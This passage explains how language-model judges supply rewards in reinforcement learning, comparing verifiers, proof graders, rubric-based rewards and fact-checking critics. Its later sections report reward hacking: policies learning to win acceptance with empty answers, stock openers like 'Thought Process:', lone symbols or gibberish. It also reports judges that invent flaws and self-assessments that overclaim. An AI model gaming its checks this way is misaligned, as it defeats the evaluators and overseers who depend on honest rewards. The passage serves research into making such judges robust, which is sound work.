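On responses from datasets outside the training data, the 3B version agreed with the human-checked labels 96.2% of the time and the 14B version 96.7%. GPT-4o scored 96.2% when it gave a direct verdict and 95.9% when it reasoned first. On the test set drawn from the same datasets as the training data, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 96.4% to 97.0%, while increasing the cost of grading from $13.09 to $20.15.

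Direct verdicts are also fast. The 7B xVerify took an average of 67 seconds to judge 200 responses, while CompassJudger, a general-purpose 7B judge, took 316 seconds on the same kind of hardware.

Averages of this kind don't show how well a judge handles difficult cases. On mathematics problems from the new datasets, the 0.5B version's accuracy was 91.9%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 80.0%. The 14B version's F1 score was 90.2%. A very small direct judge may therefore be good enough for multiple-choice questions but too weak for formulas.

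#### Verdicts after reasoning: Seed and general-verifier

The technology company ByteDance found a much larger benefit on difficult comparisons. *Seed1.5-Thinking*, its April 2025 report, describes two judges. Seed-Verifier compares the response with the reference and answers YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons first, and ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning, treating the verdict as another problem with a checkable answer. Both were right more than 98% of the time on the training examples. On 456 examples labelled by people, Seed-Verifier scored 82.7% (about 79 errors) and Seed-Thinking-Verifier scored 99.3% (about 3 errors).

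ByteDance chose those 456 examples because Seed-Verifier could not handle them consistently. The 82.7% therefore understates its accuracy in ordinary use, and the gap would be much narrower on a random sample. For example, Seed-Verifier sometimes answered YES and sometimes NO when asked whether 2¹⁹ and 524288 were equal, which they are. A judge that writes out the multiplication can confirm this, though ByteDance notes that the reasoning takes a significant amount of GPU time. The prompt for *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a later judge for scientific answers, also requires the judge to give a step-by-step analysis before its verdict and to compare answers without improving them.

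Ma and colleagues considered Gemini 2.0 too expensive to judge every response in a large training run, so they trained a much smaller model, general-verifier. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight solutions to each question in their dataset and judge which matched the reference, then trained general-verifier on those judgments. Given a question, a reference and an extracted answer, general-verifier writes a chain of reasoning and then "true" or "false". In one example, the rule had rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", but general-verifier accepted it. Both are the same amount of work.

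Out of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, general-verifier accepted 78.7% and the rule accepted 22.2%. Gemini was general-verifier's teacher, so the 78.7% measures how often general-verifier agrees with its teacher when the teacher accepts an answer. It doesn't measure how often general-verifier accepts wrong answers, which was the likelier cause of its failure on the Principia Collection.

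The choice of checker made less difference in training than those percentages suggest. Ma and colleagues trained a 4B policy for 120 steps with each checker. The policy trained with General-verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1% for the one trained with the rule, and 39.4% against 37.9% on a graduate-level science test. Its lead was less than half a point on SuperGPQA and in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the policy trained with the rule stopped improving at around step 60 while the other kept improving, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

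#### The designs on the same answers

Huang and colleagues tested several of these judges on the same mathematical answers. They used only answers that the Hugging Face rule had not accepted, which removed the easy matches. The figures are averages over four datasets.

| Judge | Parameters | Reasons first | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (not trained as a judge) | 1.5B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.49 |
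| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.5B | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| xVerify | 0.5B | No | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify | 3B | No | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier | 1.5B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 |

General-verifier found more of the correct answers than an xVerify twice its size, with the same precision. But training data mattered at least as much as reasoning, since the smallest xVerify beat the untrained reasoning model on both measures despite having a third of the parameters. General-verifier and xVerify were also trained on different examples, so we can't isolate the effect of reasoning from the table.

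The choice of judge should also depend on how hard it is to fool, not just on its accuracy on fixed answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, xVerify was far harder to fool than the judges that reasoned, although ByteDance expected reasoning to make a judge harder to exploit.

### The hybrid verifier

A judge can be used on only some of the answers. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, the judge checks only the answers that the Hugging Face rule has rejected, and its decision on those is final.

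They chose DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the untrained model in the first row of the table above, as the judge. They gave it the two answers without the question to keep it from reasoning for too long. On its own, it would have been a poor replacement for the rule, as these results on answers to DeepScaleR questions show.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.995 | 0.935 |
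| Judge alone | 0.979 | 0.774 |
| Rule first, then judge | 0.986 | 0.968 |

The judge alone missed almost a quarter of the correct answers, including some simple ones that it overcomplicated. In the hybrid, these mistakes do no harm when the rule has already accepted the answer. The combined recall is

recall of the rule + (1 − recall of the rule) × recall of the judge on the answers the rule rejects.

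The judge recognised half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, so the combined recall is 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50, or about 0.968. Even a mediocre judge raises recall in this arrangement, but precision falls slightly because the hybrid accepts the judge's false positives as well as the rule's.

Training with the hybrid reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for training with the rule, and this lead did not shrink as training continued. The gain was 5.1 points on the 2024 AIME and 3.7 on Minerva, but half a point or less on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

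A more accurate judge did not improve the result. General-verifier recognised 80% of the correct DeepScaleR answers that the rule had rejected, compared with 50% for the untrained model, but the hybrid that used general-verifier averaged 57.0%. On Skywork-OR1, a hybrid with general-verifier reached 60.6%, compared with 58.7% for the rule alone.

Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but that figure depends partly on how the judge shares hardware with the policy. Huang and colleagues moved the judge off the GPUs whenever it was idle.

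The hybrid does not protect the judge from degenerate outputs. An empty answer or a single "{" never matches a reference, so it always goes to the judge. A wrong response earns a reward if either the rule or the judge accepts it, so the hybrid is at least as easy to exploit as its judge. Huang and colleagues were using this arrangement when a policy learned to earn rewards from their fine-tuned judge with single symbols and gibberish. A penalty for responses with no extractable answer, like the one Ma and colleagues used, would catch an empty response but not a "{" inside an answer box.

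The judge also has to withstand many attempts. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses at each training step. In a run with xVerify as the judge, the average reward at step 550 was 0.56, so the rule must have rejected at least 44% of that step's responses, or about 3,600, and the judge had to check them all.

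## Building a judge where there is no reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer compares the response with it. Without one, the judge is given only the question and the response, so it has to find any error itself and will accept a wrong response if it misses the error.

GPT-OSS-120B was a reliable judge on the Principia Collection, where it had reference answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, without reference solutions, on 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts had already checked every proof. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 95% of the valid proofs but also 61% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 27% of the flawed proofs but rejected 21% of the valid ones. Checking a proof is harder than comparing two formulas, so the missing reference explains only part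 of GPT-OSS-120B's drop in reliability.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much reference material helps a judge. They prepared 48 solutions with deliberate errors for six problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. Language models graded each solution from 0 to 7, with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Two human experts scored 0.76 against each other, while the best model without the reference material scored 0.53 against the human grades. Adding the material raised the models' average by only 0.06, and some small models did worse with it. A reference solution helps less than a reference answer because the judge still has to follow the argument and find the step that fails.

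Long-form writing has a similar problem. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues describe a request for a 66-word petition to save a television series. One model wrote 688 words explaining that the request made no sense, and a person rated this reply 1 out of 5. Another wrote a 58-word appeal, which got a 4. A reference-free reward model scored the long reply higher, by 0.37 to 0.22. A much smaller model that compared each reply with a human-written one scored the short reply higher, by 0.82 to 0.45. This is a single example, and policies trained with either reward model wrote better responses than policies trained on word overlap.

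A judge with no reference answer needs another basis for deciding whether a response is correct. Developers have used expert grades, criteria written for each prompt, and outside evidence.

### Grading proofs in natural language

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a judge trained to grade proofs written in ordinary prose. The judge reads the problem, the proof and a general marking guide. It describes any issues it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal error.

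Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a website of competition mathematics and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them. The judge then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the expert's score, s′ is the judge's score, and R_format is 1 if the judge gives both an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scores a proof 0 and the judge scores it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

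#### Checking the judge's criticisms

A judge can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invents the flaw it describes. Kong and colleagues found that correct scores with wrong explanations are common. When they also required a model's explanation to agree with the expert's, the share of flawed proofs that counted as correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across models.

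Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the judge's criticisms. Mathematicians graded a set of the judge's evaluations on whether the issues were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. Its grade became a third factor in the judge's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The judge now earns nothing for a correct score if the meta-verifier detects that the judge invented a flaw. The meta-verifier's task is also narrower than the judge's. If the judge flags a division by zero in step 4, the meta-verifier can check that step directly.

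On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's evaluations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality grades and the reward, so part of the rise may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The trained judge then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in one go tends to call the proof correct, even when the judge can easily find a flaw. They made the policy's evaluation of its own proof part of the reward:

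R = R_format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

In this formula, s is the judge's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gives its own proof, and m is the quality of the policy's self-evaluation. The table gives the reward when the format is right and m is 1.

| Judge's score for the proof | Policy's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
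| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that cannot solve a problem earns more by admitting this than by claiming its proof is correct, and still more if it can repair the proof. But the judge, not a mathematician, assigns the score s, so if the judge overlooks a flaw, the policy earns 1.00 for calling the flawed proof perfect and less for admitting the flaw.

#### Replacing the experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps.

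1. The judge evaluates each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every evaluation that reports an issue, also several times, and a majority decides whether the issue is real.
3. If enough confirmed evaluations agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no evaluation contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

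Repeating the evaluation helps when the judge finds a flaw only some of the time. If each evaluation has a 20% chance of finding it, eight independent evaluations all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 all miss it less than once in a million. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw the judge never recognizes. The procedure would label the flawed proof correct and train the next judge on that label. Human grading is what keeps this judge accurate, and its influence weakens with each round that adds no new human grades.

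#### Competition results

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and earned 73.8% of the points at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the learned judge's accuracy.

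The scores depend on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and evaluated each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 evaluations. The scores therefore reflect the judge's value in selecting proofs as well as in training, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The IMO result equals 35 of 42 points, the same score Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved that year. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

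#### Later proof graders

Kong and colleagues built a similar judge in 2026 from about 2,000 expert annotations. The meta-verifier, which graded the judge, was GPT-OSS-120B, the model that accepted 61% of flawed proofs when it worked alone. Here it only had to compare the judge's analysis with an expert's reference analysis, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

They added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs.

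| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (35B) | 76.1% | 48.4% |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for the explanation as well | 66.1% | 27.9% |
| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 20.2% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 23.0% |
| Eight verdicts, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 20.0% |

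Rewarding the explanation reduced false positives by 4.8 points, which is at most five proofs in a test of this size. The extra annotations came mostly from flawed proofs and made the judge too quick to reject proofs. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples.

Even the final judge would be a risky source of reward on hard problems. At the rates in the table, if one proof in ten were valid, only 37% of the rewards would go to valid proofs. Kong and colleagues used their judge to score a benchmark and did not train a policy with it.

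Small models have also learned to write proofs by training on graded rewards. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes QED-Nano, a 4B model that was trained first to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs and then with rewards based on grading rubrics. It scored 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 56.9% with a search procedure that used about 22 times as many tokens.

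#### Where Lean replaces the judge

Developers do not need a learned judge when a problem and its proof can be written in Lean, because Lean can check the proof. AlphaProof was trained this way, and Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, another Lean-based system, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes rewards from Lean for individual steps as well as whole proofs. Natural-language graders remain useful for proofs that nobody has translated into Lean and for training models to write the informal reasoning that guides a formal proof.

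### Marking a response against a rubric

In medicine, a good response usually has to do several things at once, and there is no way to prove the whole response correct. A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and a second model to grade the policy's responses against them.

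In their explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall (a common mistake the response should avoid). If the only criterion is that the answer matches the reference, the formula reduces to an ordinary correct-or-incorrect reward.

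#### A worked example

One of their prompts describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for the full deficit. The reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky.

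The criteria below are shortened from their rubric, and the two responses are invented. Response A uses the patient's data to calculate 780 mEq, recommends giving all of it within four hours and warns that overcorrection has risks. Response B recommends about 150 mEq and explains that correcting the whole deficit quickly would be dangerous, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
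|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full deficit (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (important) | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
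| Notes that the deficit calls for cautious treatment (optional) | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Total** | **5.3** | **2.6** | **2.6** |

Both responses get 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49, although A recommends five times the reference dose. The fourth criterion has two parts, and A satisfies only the first. If the judge gives A credit for the whole criterion anyway, A's reward rises to 3.3 / 5.3 = 0.62 and training favours the dangerous answer.

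In Gunjal and colleagues' implicit version, the judge reads the response with the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. Because the rubric items have no fixed weights, the judge could let the wrong dose outweigh everything else in A. The implicit version gave better results overall, but it is harder to see why a response got its rating.

#### Training results

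Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7B policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They evaluated it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this table use the implicit version.

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
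| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points over a plain rating, so dividing the judgment into criteria helps even when no expert supplies the content. This rubric did about as well as rating each response against a reference. Giving the rubric writer the reference added another 3.9 points. The best rubrics therefore still depend partly on a reference answer. The judge never sees it, but a criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" contains its main fact.

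The rubric also helped weaker judges. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% for those trained with plain ratings.

The details of the rubric mattered less. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

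GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored higher there too. A graduate-level multiple-choice science test is a more independent check. The policy trained with implicit rubric rewards beat the policy trained with plain ratings by up to 7% on the science test and up to 31% on HealthBench, both in relative terms.

#### When the criteria are incomplete

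A rubric's accuracy depends on the expertise of whoever wrote it. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response contains correct information", did worse than criteria written for each prompt. A criterion that general doesn't help the judge find the error. When models wrote prompt-specific rubrics without reference answers, the HealthBench score ranged from 31.1% with a 32B Qwen model as the writer to 34.2% with GPT-4o.

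Even good criteria need an accurate judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared judges with the majority view of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Policies learned to exploit such errors. A rubric also has no criterion for a false statement that its writer did not anticipate, so a response can meet every criterion and add an invented drug interaction without losing any reward.

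### Naming one fact to check

A biography of a real person might contain 30 factual claims, and a rubric written in advance cannot cover every possible false claim. Checking all 30 against an encyclopaedia is reliable but slow. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to read each biography and name one fact that is probably wrong. An outside validator then checks only that fact.

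Their method relies on a simple equivalence. A biography is fully correct if its worst claim is correct, so a judge that could always find the worst claim would need to check nothing else. In symbols, R(s, a, c) is 1 if response a to prompt s passes check c, and 0 if it fails. Training looks for

max over policies, min over critics, of E[ R(s, a, c) ]

where the policy writes a and the critic chooses c. If the validator finds that the named fact is wrong, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. If the fact is right, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

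It matters a great deal which fact is checked. After training, the larger of the two policies wrote eight-sentence biographies with about 27 facts, of which three were wrong. Checking one fact at random would find an error only 11% of the time, so 89% of these biographies would earn the reward. A perfect critic would find an error in every biography that had one. A poor critic lets errors through, but it cannot get a true fact marked as false, because the validator makes the final judgment.

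#### Results on biographies and code

Wu and colleagues used 120 people from a Wikipedia dataset for training and 50 for testing. The policy wrote ten biographies of each person, and the critic proposed four checks for each biography. The validator was FactScore, which compares facts with Wikipedia. Instead of GRPO, they used direct preference optimization, which makes responses that passed more likely relative to those that failed. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8B model.

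| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model, no outside check | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the fact the critic names | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic reduced validator calls by a factor of 5.7, and the policy made slightly fewer errors than with exhaustive checking. This count leaves out the compute used to train and run the critic. FactScore also supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so an error in it could have raised both.

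No list of tests can cover every input to a program, so for code the critic proposes a test that the program is likely to fail. With 2,000 training problems and 192,000 test runs, this method raised a 7B model's average on several coding benchmarks from 50.8% to 53.2%. Ordinary training on the dataset's own tests reached 52.3%, using about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs.

#### When the evidence is weak

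The reward's accuracy here depends on the validator's evidence. When Wu and colleagues trained a 4B model with random verdicts in place of the validator's, its share of correct facts fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. A short or inaccurate Wikipedia page about a person would cause a milder version of the same problem.

The check also can't detect facts that the policy leaves out. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic instead of training it alongside the policy, the share of correct facts reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the policy achieved this partly by writing less, and it gave 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. Rewarding completeness would require a separate criterion, such as a list of events that the biography must mention.

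This method works only where someone can build a validator for the narrow question. A critic could flag one doubtful step in a prose proof or one doubtful claim in a legal argument, but deciding whether it holds may require another learned judge. DeepSeek-AI's meta-verifier is such a judge. It has a narrower task than the proof grader, but it relies on training on human grades instead of outside evidence.

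## How a training run collapses into a single word or an empty answer

A judge sometimes accepts a response that contains no answer, even when it has a reference answer to compare against. Three research groups have recorded training runs where the policy stopped attempting the questions and gave such responses instead. Zhao and colleagues saw this with a large general-purpose judge, and Huang and colleagues saw it with a small fine-tuned one. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) repeated one training set-up with ten random seeds on each of two datasets, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens.

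| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Fine-tuned 1.5B model, after a matching rule | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Training questions | 30,000 from the web | DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | 500 from MATH or 500 from GSM8K |
| Update rule | REINFORCE | GRPO | GRPO |
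| Typical output after the collapse | "Thought Process:" | "{" or random characters | Empty string |

### Two words under a 72B judge

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident when one of their training runs failed. The policy could write up to 1,024 tokens per response, but its responses shrank to fewer than 30. At the same time, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, rose sharply. Neither happened in a comparison run that did not collapse. The failed run went through its 30,000 questions once, 128 at a time, so the collapse took fewer than 235 rounds.

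The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." They list 13 responses that cover over 99% of the outputs, and none contains an answer. The list doesn't include "Solution", which they also name as an output of the run. The judge rated about 90% of the responses correct.

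The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but a rough calculation suggests this was too small to prevent the collapse. If the starting model would write "Thought Process:" and stop in one of a million attempts, and the policy comes to do so almost every time, the penalty is 0.01 × log(1,000,000) = 0.14. By comparison, when rewards are 0 or 1, an accepted response scores at least 2 points more than a rejected one after normalization.

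### Symbols and gibberish under a fine-tuned judge

Huang and colleagues made their judge by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. This raised its precision and recall on fixed sets of answers, so they expected it to improve training as well.

GPT-4o served as an oracle to check the rewards. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 sampled training questions, and the training reward was compared with the reward GPT-4o would have given. The two stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped while the oracle reward did not, and towards the end of the run the oracle reward fell steeply. Most of the responses that the judge wrongly rewarded were either a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters.

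The policy generated 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million before the gap appeared. Someone who compared the rewards only during the first 400 iterations would have found nothing wrong.

The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on the mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from training with the matching rule alone. This score overstates how well the run went, because accuracy had collapsed by the end.

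The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rule. On WebInstruct-Verified, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. With rewards of 0 or 1, a gap that size means about one response in five earned a reward that GPT-4o would not have given.

The lack of a KL penalty in these runs cannot fully explain the collapse. When Huang and colleagues kept the same settings but used the original model, before fine-tuning, as the judge, the training reward stayed close to the oracle's.

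### Empty answers in repeated runs

Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per step, or 8,000 responses per run. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 responses, only 2.5% of the total. By that definition, half of the MATH runs and almost a third of the GSM8K runs collapsed.

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
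| Median wrong acceptances per run | 168 | 86 |
| Mean wrong acceptances per run | 655 | 665 |
| Average precision | 52.5% | 78.6% |

The means are far above the medians because a few runs were much more extreme than the others. In the worst GSM8K run, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 responses, only 7.3% of the rewards went to correct answers, and the policy ended up writing nothing. The other two collapsed GSM8K runs were much milder, with 275 and 236 wrong acceptances. In each, more than 80% of the rewards went to correct answers, and responses averaged 40 and 34 words at the end.

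Across all 20 runs, the judge wrongly accepted 13,190 responses, and 11,594 of them (88%) were empty. The worst GSM8K run supplied 43% of the total, so the 88% reflects the worst runs more than a typical one. Among the other wrongly accepted responses, 33 on MATH repeated the word "Assistant", and more than 200 on GSM8K resembled the stock instruction "You are a helpful assistant".

The count of wrong acceptances is approximate because Li and colleagues treated a response as correct only if it contained the text of the reference answer or a matching number. A correct answer in another form, such as 45° for π/4, would count as a wrong acceptance. This error cannot affect the empty responses, but it could push a borderline run over the threshold of 200.

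#### A collapse step by step

In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, and then its responses quickly got shorter. At step 167, it answered a question about a number with exactly 16 divisors by repeating the programming term "AuthProvider" more than 30 times, and the judge accepted the answer. By step 170, the policy was writing empty strings. The judge wrongly accepted 216 responses in this run, of which 200 were empty or nearly empty.

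If the policy kept writing empty strings until step 500, it wrote about 5,300 of them, and the judge accepted fewer than 4%. So the policy can get stuck on empty responses even when they are rarely rewarded. When all four responses to a question are empty and the judge rejects them all, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, so nothing moves the policy back towards real solutions.

False rewards may not be the only reason that responses shrink, because unstable training of a very small model could also shorten them. When Li and colleagues used a judge they had hardened against such exploits, two of the ten MATH runs still ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words, although the judge wrongly accepted fewer than 200 responses in each run. The worst GSM8K run is a clearer case of reward hacking, because the judge accepted at least 70% of everything the policy wrote.

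#### Whether the size of the policy matters

The main policy in these experiments had only 0.5 billion parameters. By the researchers' approximate measure, it answered 15.4% of MATH questions and 6.2% of GSM8K questions correctly during training, so it rarely earned rewards by answering correctly.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7B policy on MATH with the same judge. In three runs, the judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 responses, and its precision averaged 85%. No run reached the threshold for a collapse. Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger policy solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but did not stop exploiting it.

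The difference in precision is large, but the evidence that a 7B policy collapses less often is weak. The 7B policy's counts are close to the small policy's median of 168. If it collapsed in half of all runs, as the small policy did, three runs without a collapse would happen one time in eight. The 7B policies that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained both collapsed.

Training does not always collapse, even when the judge is easy to fool. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5B policy three times against a judge that accepts many non-answers, and found no exploitation within 300 steps. They also trained one against Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge. Only 5 of its 76,800 responses matched any of the 14 kinds of exploit they monitored, such as lone symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. But 300 steps may have been too few for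 exploitation to appear, since in Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs the same judge was not exploited until step 400 or later.

### Why a judge accepts a non-answer

Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt, like Su and colleagues' prompt, tells the judge to answer NO if a solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues tested judges with ten responses that should all get a NO: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", some of them translated into other languages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the 72B judge from their collapsed run accepted these responses 87.6% of the time on average.

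There are three plausible explanations. The judge may solve the question itself and ignore the response, mistake an opener for the start of a correct solution, or invent the missing answer. The evidence for each comes from different judges, and more than one could apply to the same judge.

#### Solving the question instead of checking the response

Suppose the question is how many pens are in four boxes of six, the reference answer is 24, and the policy writes "Solution". A judge that solves the question itself gets 24 and answers YES because its own answer, rather than the policy's response, matches the reference.

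Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this occasionally, and other models less often. They suggest this is why false positive rates in the Qwen2.5 family do not fall steadily with size. The 0.5B model had the lowest rate, the 1.5B and 3B models had much higher ones, the 7B and 14B models had lower rates again, and the rate rose at 32B and 72B. They hypothesize that the smallest model compares text literally, the 1.5B and 3B models accept anything roughly similar, the 7B and 14B models compare answers properly, and the largest two solve the question themselves. They leave the mechanism to future work.

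They ran one test relevant to whether a judge accepts non-answers because it solves the question. They removed the question from the prompt and left the response and the reference answer. If so, the judge should stop accepting non-answers when it cannot see the question. The table gives the average false positive rate over the ten responses.

| Dataset | 72B judge, with question | 72B judge, without | 7B judge, with question | 7B judge, without |
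|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject exam questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On mathematics, the 72B judge's false acceptances depended almost entirely on seeing the question. Zhao and colleagues call this a partial validation of their hypothesis. It doesn't show that the judge was solving the problems, because the other explanations could also require it to see the question.

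The results on AIME problems count against a literal version of the hypothesis. The 72B judge accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of them, and LLaMA3-8B accepted the ten responses 82.0% of the time on average. Both gave their verdicts without writing any working, and an 8B model is very unlikely to have solved four-fifths of these competition problems that way. A weaker version would still fit the results, in which the judge may only be checking whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question, which it always does.

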